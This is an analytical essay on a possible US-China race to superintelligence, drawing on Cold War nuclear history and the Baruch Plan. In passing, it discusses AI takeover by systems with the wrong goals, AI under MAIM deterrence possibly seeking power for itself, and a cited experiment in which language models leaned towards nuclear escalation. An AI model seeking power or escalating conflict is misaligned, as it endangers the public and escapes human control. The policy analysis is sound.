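The first point is weaker than it looks. Aschenbrenner thought that China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI but would do so as the technology improved. A country might sensibly want to get ahead before its rival starts, but that is a reason to compete quietly, because a public "Manhattan Project" would likely prompt the rival to start too.

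Katzke and Futerman also argue that spying creates a dilemma for the United States. If China can steal American research, the United States gets no lasting lead, but if it can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

In one war game about AI, players whose countries had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, but they did not face the consequences of a real nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues agree that states have fought preventive wars, but they give several reasons to doubt that China would strike. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not stop the other side's programme. It is also hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was in an intelligence explosion. A government might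 then take risks like those the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

A race could also cause a war that neither government planned. If armed forces rush to automate, leaders will have less time to make decisions in a crisis and may rely too much on AI advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 experiment in which language models showed tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Small autonomous weapons could do serious damage without crossing an obvious line, until the victim felt it had to respond on a much larger scale. Rendall and colleagues add that AI strength is hard to measure, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. AI could also help prevent war, for instance by monitoring arms agreements or giving calmer advice than frightened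 officials would. But these benefits depend on using AI carefully, which a government in a hurry is less likely to do.

### Whether people would control the winning AI

Even a country that won without a war would have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could provide a decisive advantage should raise their estimate of the danger. An AI that could defeat every army on Earth would be the worst kind of system to lose control of. It would probably also have to improve very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and this would leave researchers little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

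Supporters of racing can reply that slowing down AI would also slow down safety research, which depends on more capable AI. Researchers may not learn how to control a superhuman system by studying weak ones, and better systems could do much of the research.

*Against racing to AGI* answers with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it has built stays below the most capable AI it could handle safely. Safety research raises the safe limit, and tests show how close the developer is to it. But a failed test helps only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder, which makes testing less useful. Speed is a problem even if AI does the safety research, because doubling the pace of development halves the time each generation of AI has to work on safety before a more capable one replaces it.

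This argument is convincing when two countries are nearly level. It is less convincing against Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have a lead so that it can stop. His plan requires a government willing to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current one would. They say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend, and that its job cuts in early 2025 targeted most federal employees who worked on AI. The government still tests frontier models, however, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. More generally, a leading country may not know how large its lead is, or may keep finding reasons to protect it.

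Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Even a reliable method of making AI obey would directly remove only one, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. People could still use obedient AI to seize power, and a frightened rival could still start a war. Competition could push people to hand over decisions to AI until they no longer controlled their own institutions, or a series of rapid disruptions could bring those institutions down. Laws, treaties and public debate can reduce these risks, but they take time, and AI cannot speed them up much.

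The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is that people could misuse an obedient AI. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. A president, general or company boss who wants to stage a coup today needs thousands of people to cooperate, including soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders. An AI army might carry out those orders. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it, especially if a small group developed the system quickly and in secret.

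Aschenbrenner recognises the danger and warns that a dictator with a robot army would never have to fear a rebellion. For the United States, he wants a proper government chain of command and trusts the constitution's separation of powers. Supporters of racing can add that a Chinese victory would lead straight to the outcome Katzke and Futerman fear, while an American one might not. Katzke and Futerman agree that they would prefer a world led by a democratic United States. But they think that to preserve democracy, an AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and that nobody is likely to work out how to build such an AI during a race. Aschenbrenner does not say how the separation of powers would survive once a president no longer needed people to carry out orders.

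### Whether rivals could hold back

If racing is this dangerous, both sides should want to avoid it, but supporters of racing argue that the two countries are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* starts from this view and revises it in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
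|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the paper defends the first two changes, but they are not enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third row, a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore favours racing. Only the last change gives a country a reason to hold back, so the conclusion depends on cooperation being both possible and valuable. If a two-sided race were worse than letting the rival win, a country should hold back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but do not include it in their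 payoffs.

Some opponents of racing argue that no rival is certain to race, and that American restraint would make China less likely to do so. They do not claim that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race. As evidence that no full race had begun by 2025, they point out that governments had invested little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. Both countries could also gain from working together on safety tests, methods of controlling AI and ways to stop terrorists from misusing it.

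Katzke and Futerman reach a similar result with more extreme numbers. They give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They infer that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement. But the threshold is low because 10 is so much larger than 2, and a government that saw a large prize in winning alone would not accept that threshold.

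With these payoffs the countries are in a stag hunt, so fear of the breakout that worries Aschenbrenner could be enough to start a race. Katzke and Futerman reply that satellites can see the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, and that such a project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. The first claim is plausible for now, though they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could weaken it. The second is more doubtful. Companies build their most capable models as general-purpose products, and a training run for the next chatbot could look much like one for superintelligence. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the work inside the data centres, and a government might worry about what else they would learn there.

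They also think an agreement would need little enforcement, because two rational governments would have no reason to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree. They expect that even small violations might require very strong penalties, and admit that there are few concrete proposals for such penalties. Economic sanctions are the obvious starting point, but they usually work slowly, and a country close to a decisive advantage might not care about them.

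### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some researchers think that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world with AI, and that states, knowing this, would not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear states from attacking each other.

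A rival could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this cheaper and less likely to fail than spending huge sums on a race. They also think that without such restraint, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, Aschenbrenner's plan would fail, because China would not let the United States turn its lead into dominance.

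The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, while its rival was still building an advanced AI system. For the threat to work, the rivals need to know what would trigger an attack, have some means of carrying it out, and be able to keep the fighting from spreading.

Agreeing on a trigger would be difficult because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. *Against racing to AGI* describes a government that has to decide whether to bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training an extremely advanced system there. Both sides also have to believe in the danger beforehand. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy will not expect anyone to attack its data centres, so the threat will not deter it. David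 Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, does not reject the whole idea. In his critique, *Refining MAIM*, he asks what would have to change for the plan to meet the conditions for deterrence.

States may also struggle to find a workable attack. They have rarely done severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, even in wartime, and a frontier AI project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a national programme. For different views, they cite Abecassis, *Superintelligence Strategy* and a commentary on it by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Even a successful attack on a data centre would not erase what researchers had learned. As chips and algorithms improved, developers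 could eventually match today's largest systems with smaller clusters in more places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to delay AI rather than stop it.

If sabotage and hacking failed, a state would have only missiles left to use, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues question whether a state would go to war with a nuclear power over AI research, citing *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, in which Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against MAIM. The threat would not deter rivals who didn't believe it, and leaders who carried it out might not be able to control what followed. *Against racing to AGI* cites Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney, and Rehman and his co-authors for reasons to think that MAIM would be unstable.

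Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that under MAIM each rival would want AI systems that could outwit and overpower the other's, and that such systems might be more likely to seek power for themselves. On the other hand, slower progress would give researchers more time to solve the problem of control and diplomats more time to negotiate. They leave open whether deterrence is worth trying, partly because a race could also lead to nuclear war.

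Doubts about MAIM also affect the earlier argument about war. The less likely China is to attack American data centres, the less MAIM can restrain the United States, but the less likely racing is to start a war. A critic can consistently hold that an attack is too unlikely to deter anyone reliably and still likely enough to make racing reckless. But a critic who rejects MAIM largely because an attack is unlikely must use the same low probability when judging the danger of a race.

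### Where the two sides differ

Both sides in this dispute believe that superintelligence may be possible soon and could be extremely dangerous. An example from *The Manhattan Trap* shows how they can still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about survival will then go ahead, despite the danger to everyone.

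Those who favour racing think that the 20% would stay the same or rise if the United States held back. Their opponents think that American restraint, especially with an agreement, could push it below 10%, which would reverse the decision. They disagree partly about China's intentions and partly about whether inspectors could detect a breakout in time. They also disagree about how fast a breakout would be, since a slow one would give the other side months to respond, while a sudden intelligence explosion might give it days.

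They also disagree about the 10%. Aschenbrenner believes a country with a healthy lead would use it to lower the risk, whereas his critics expect racing to raise the risk and leave less time to deal with it. A country's behaviour while ahead would be better evidence than its stated intentions. If an American government or company gave up several months of its lead to fix a safety problem, Aschenbrenner's plan would become more credible.

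Finally, the example treats Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad. If the United States thought extinction more than twice as bad, and expected China to keep control of its own AI, it would hold back even at 10% and 20%. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar position on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Many supporters of racing would say that permanent totalitarian rule is almost as bad as extinction, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement. Evidence could do more to settle what China intends, which matters to every other part of the argument.

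## Mistaken races: the German bomb, the missile gap and the evidence on China

Governments have badly misjudged rivals' weapons programmes. In the Second World War the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had already decided not to try to build one in time for the war. Around 1960 many Americans thought they were losing a missile race that the Soviet Union had barely entered. American intelligence made the opposite mistake in the late 1940s, when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. A government trying to work out whether China is racing to superintelligence could make either kind of mistake.

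### The race against Germany

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Many refugee scientists joined the American project because of it.

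The German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed most of the research to civilian bodies. German physicists continued a small reactor project but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States did not know about the German army's decision, and in the summer of 1942 the American army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

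General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the mission found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg, where he had been teaching. Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon, because the Germans were still doing early reactor experiments and had no factories for making bomb material. British intelligence had come to much the same view at the start of 1944, but Groves wanted more proof. He got it in April 1945, when Alsos seized a large stock of German uranium ore and the last experimental reactor.

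By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the German threat. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the committee overseeing the project had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in May 1943. The project would cost about $2 billion, which officials would have to justify to Congress. Some of them also expected the bomb to be useful against the Soviet Union. Most of the people building the bomb never heard what Alsos had found.

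Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, did hear, and asked to leave. He had joined only because he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, and is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled Groves saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though after four decades he may not have remembered the exact words. The colleagues who stayed most often told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in Japan, and others feared for their careers.

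An American crash programme to build superintelligence could outlast its original purpose in the same way. By the time there was proof that China was not competing, thousands of people might already have jobs and contracts in the programme and new reasons to continue it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets would have in a few years. The columnist Joseph Alsop published much higher figures, and John F. Kennedy, then a senator, repeated his warnings.

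| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, August 1958 | 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Alsop, summer 1958 | 1,000 in 1961 |
| Intelligence agencies, June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| Intelligence agencies, September 1961, with new satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
| Later historians | about 4 |

The early estimates were so high partly because analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed the government would want that many. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and those flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Satellites began to photograph the rest that August. The first Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered only a few and waited for a better one. He had also boasted that his factories were turning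 out missiles like sausages, which made the high estimates easier to believe.

Khrushchev gained prestige from those estimates, and some Americans benefited too. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The US Air Force and its suppliers wanted money for missiles, and in June 1961 the Air Force put the Soviet total at 120 or more. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, correctly thought the Soviets had only a few, though a low estimate also served their interests.

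The United States kept building missiles after the photographs came in. Kennedy's administration settled on 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to compensate. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this build-up the false alarm caused, but the alarm helped to justify an American expansion that the Soviets then tried to match.

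### The Soviet bomb that came early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it a few days later. Yet on 20 September, while other officials were confirming the test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) circulated a report that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely.

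American officials had thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and they did not know how much its spies had learned from Los Alamos. They also underestimated how much Stalin would spend. After Hiroshima he made the bomb a top priority, put his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge, and let him take almost any labour or material he wanted. Germany had begun the war with better physicists and stronger industry than the Soviet Union, but its leaders never gave the bomb that priority. In both cases, whether the government paid for a full-scale programme predicted the result better than the country's scientific talent did.

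The surprise contributed to President Truman's announcement in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, that the United States would work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. A government that wrongly assumes its rival is years behind may have to make such decisions in a hurry.

### Who says that China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks Americans are repeating the missile gap mistake. In a 2026 chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", which Rendall and colleagues quote with approval. In an earlier article in The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI is between American companies.

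He and three co-authors then wrote the 2026 paper "When the chips are down", which traces who promotes the story. One co-author, Yi-Ling Lu, sets out its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

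These interests are a good reason to check the claim against evidence from China, but they do not show that it is false. A company selling AI to the Pentagon would profit from the alarm whether or not China was racing. The companies also do not all want the same policy. According to Lu, Anthropic's chief executive uses the danger of Chinese AI to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

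### What China is doing

Much of that evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants AI used throughout its economy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). The "AI+" initiative, China's main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the state planning commission has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine.

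The spending figures fit this account. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Lin Junyang, an Alibaba scientist, saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, according to testimony that FDD (2026), a think tank hawkish on China, gave to another congressional committee. This shows that the Chinese companies are behind, but they could still be racing.

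Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes his speech as a sign that the Communist Party now thinks the same, because the Chinese state builds computing centres and funds research while expecting private companies to turn breakthroughs into products. But Wu was speaking for a company that sells computing power. Inferring Beijing's ambitions from his requires support from official documents, which are much more cautious.

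The most important such document is the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identifies it as the first major national policy document to mention AGI. The plan says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". But a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* points out that five-year plans usually affect how the party judges provincial leaders for promotion, so even a single clause could attract money. Whether detailed programmes follow will show how much the clause matters.

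Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) object that China is both applying AI and pursuing AGI, and that the state supports several routes to AGI besides large language models, including AI modelled on the brain. Several leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. If so, money for factory robots could also advance AGI, which weakens the common argument that China's interest in robots shows it is not interested in AGI. This does not show that China is in a hurry, since a government supporting several slow routes is not acting as if superintelligence were a few years away.

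A lot of state money is available. Chan mentions a new $138 billion venture capital fund with embodied AI as a key target, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-controlled Bank of China. The biggest effort is in chips, where Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to free China from foreign suppliers. Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, in a market where Nvidia's share was 90% or more before 2023. China will need these chips if it ever tries to build superintelligence, but it also needs them for ordinary AI, and it would want its own supply in either case because the United States keeps restricting sales.

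Public evidence suggests that China's government is racing to make chips and spread AI through its economy, and that some Chinese companies hope to build superintelligence. There is little sign of a national programme to build it first.

### China's international organisation

China has also proposed its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it suggested in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the headquarters is in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents it as an attempt to shape global rules outside the United Nations system. The UN's secretary-general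 nevertheless attended the signing and said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. Press accounts mention no shared laboratory, limits on development or inspectors. The most concrete promise at its launch was China's offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. So far, WAICO is therefore closer to a diplomatic forum than to a CERN or an IAEA.

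The launch of the 29-country AI organisation provides little evidence about whether China is racing. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that President Xi used his speech there to ask for AI to stay under human control and to object to stretching the idea of national security. A government that feared superintelligence might say this, but so might one that wanted fewer export controls and more foreign users for its models. Joining an agreement that let outsiders inspect Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence, because China would have to give up some secrecy.

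### How a belief can start a race

A false belief can change what both countries do. In a stag hunt, each side holds back only while it is confident enough that the other will too. Reports that China is racing could destroy American confidence even if nothing in China had changed. The United States would then accelerate, which would give China a real reason to do the same.

Part of this may already have happened with chips. Officials in the Biden administration restricted chip sales partly because they feared China would reach AGI first. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan thinks the American controls of 2022 and 2023, together with earlier ones, turned this into an urgent national effort. Americans can now cite that effort as proof of a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look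 for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. Chan acknowledges that the controls have also slowed Chinese AI in the short term, so a possible spiral is a risk to weigh against that benefit.

Talk of a race also affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's impression, but in Washington, too, companies use China as an argument against regulation.

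### Telling a real race from a reported one

Speeches and test scores are poor evidence that a country is racing to superintelligence, because a country that only wants a strong AI industry would produce them too. Better evidence would be behaviour that makes sense only if its government thinks superintelligence is close and wants to get there first.

| What to watch | In a race to superintelligence | In a broad drive to use AI | China by late 2026 |
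|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state gathers scarce chips into one or a few projects | Companies keep their own chips | No sign of a concerted move to pool them |
| Foreign chips | The state takes all it can get | It gives up some to help its own chipmakers | Beijing told companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 |
| Research | The best models and methods become secret | Companies publish to win users | Most leading companies still release their best models |
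| Scientists | The state restricts their movement and contacts | They travel and change jobs freely | The state has told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States |

The H200 decision is especially telling because a government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would be unlikely to turn away powerful chips to protect companies whose own chips might catch up later. The travel advice suggests the opposite, but it could also reflect a fear of arrests or of losing trade secrets.

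A sudden turn to secrecy can be evidence of a race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear fission, guessed that the scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all stopped releasing their best models within a few months of each other, American analysts should first rule out commercial reasons, such as a wish to charge for the models, and then take the change as seriously as Flyorov took the missing articles.

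These signs may not reveal a small secret project, though one without much computing power would be unlikely to overtake the American companies. A change of policy is the greater danger. The Soviet bomb programme was modest until August 1945, when Stalin responded to Hiroshima by giving it almost unlimited resources. It tested a bomb four years later. China already has the companies, power stations and growing chip industry that a crash programme would need, so it could be racing by 2028 even if the evidence shows that it is not in 2026.

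## The Baruch Plan: international ownership of a dangerous technology

In June 1946, ten months after Stalin began his crash programme to build an atomic bomb, the United States offered to give up its own bombs if an international body took control of all the dangerous parts of every country's nuclear industry. This offer, known as the Baruch Plan, is the closest precedent for proposals to put the most advanced AI under a single international authority. It never took effect, and people still disagree about why.

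### Why inspectors would not be enough

The plan began as a report for the US State Department. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The group finished its report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

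*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious solution, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep their word. Much of the work of producing atomic power is also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to find out whether a lawful plant was secretly helping to make bombs. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question the staff as well as read the meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students. Few good scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research might not recognise a new kind of plant. Any country that suspected another of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

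The consultants' answer was to change who could lawfully do the work. If only an international agency may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with a monopoly on:

- finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
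- research on atomic explosives

This could work because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, small research reactors and, under licence, some power stations.

The power stations were a weak point. The consultants hoped to make the stations' fuel safe by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in another form of the same element so that it would still produce power but be hard to use in a bomb. They admitted that a country could reverse this, but thought that turning one station's fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years. Other scientists soon objected that the idea was impractical. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode written partly with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the hope was misguided and that later experience has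 not supported it.

The Authority would have had at most a token guard, so any country could have seized the plants on its soil. To make this less tempting, the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one government seized its share, the others could seize theirs to avoid falling behind. But this would have meant building dangerous plants inside the Soviet Union, which was still struggling with its first experimental reactor.

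### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. According to the US Energy Department's history of the project, OSTI's *international control*, Baruch accepted most of the report, and his one major change was to add enforcement. The consultants had said nothing about punishment to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

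In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto any penalty, and he wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

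Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other countries could go to war without a UN vote. Baruch also left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans that removing the veto was essential.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal that began with disarmament. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of scientific information and make sure countries kept to the treaty, but they would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

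The Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking, and on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. These would also have come under the Security Council, so the concession was smaller than it might seem.

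At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

### Who would go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they could not agree on the order in which to get there. The American plan had roughly four steps:

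1. Countries ratify a charter, and the United States shares the scientific information that the Authority needs to begin.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
3. It takes over the dangerous plants, builds others in more countries and receives American technical knowledge.
4. Once controls and punishments are working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

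If the agreement had collapsed after the second step, the United States would have learned a great deal about Soviet uranium and atomic facilities. It would still have had its bombs, and perhaps more of them, since the plan set no date for it to stop production. The survey was supposed to cover every country, but the United States had less to lose from it because it had already disclosed its main plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were secrecy about its progress and its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

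The Soviet government also had reason to fear an attack. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that one difficulty was that military planners did not know what to hit. An honest report by international inspectors could have revealed the locations of targets.

If the two sides had followed the Soviet order of steps and the agreement had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable way to tell whether Soviet scientists were still working on one. It would still have had its experts, so it could have started building bombs again. But American leaders were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which their forces there were too small to stop.

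In principle, the two sides could have made concessions at the same time, for example by trading a few bombs for access to each Soviet region. A State Department plan of December 1945 partly allowed for this by letting later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. When Secretary of State Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of his proposal to the Soviets that month, Truman made him restore them.

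A gradual exchange would still have been hard to arrange, because each side had a weakness to hide. In January 1946 one group of American war planners assumed the United States had 196 bombs, when it had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Trading bombs one by one would have revealed the shortage to Stalin. The concessions also differed in kind, because the United States could rebuild a bomb it gave up, but the Soviet Union could not make the location of a mine secret again after disclosing it.

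Even with a fair order, inspections would have been a problem because they would have given one side a military advantage as well as building confidence. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have been thorough enough to satisfy the United States without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

The consultants had left this problem to the diplomats. They wrote that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. This is true of a plan in full operation, but a plan can only reach that point if both sides feel safe at every step.

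### Four explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that he would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, or a deal that might lock in the American lead, when he was close to having his own weapon. That overstates how close he was, because the first Soviet test was still almost three years away. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, so his account suggests that both governments were unwilling to give up the bomb.

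Others blame the American terms. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents the report as a chance to avoid the arms race and says the Soviet Union rejected it only after Baruch had amended it. Zaidi and Dafoe also criticise Baruch, who refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. But several of the terms that hurt the Soviet Union most, including early control of raw materials and late disarmament, were already in the consultants' report, and removing Baruch's punishments would not have changed that order.

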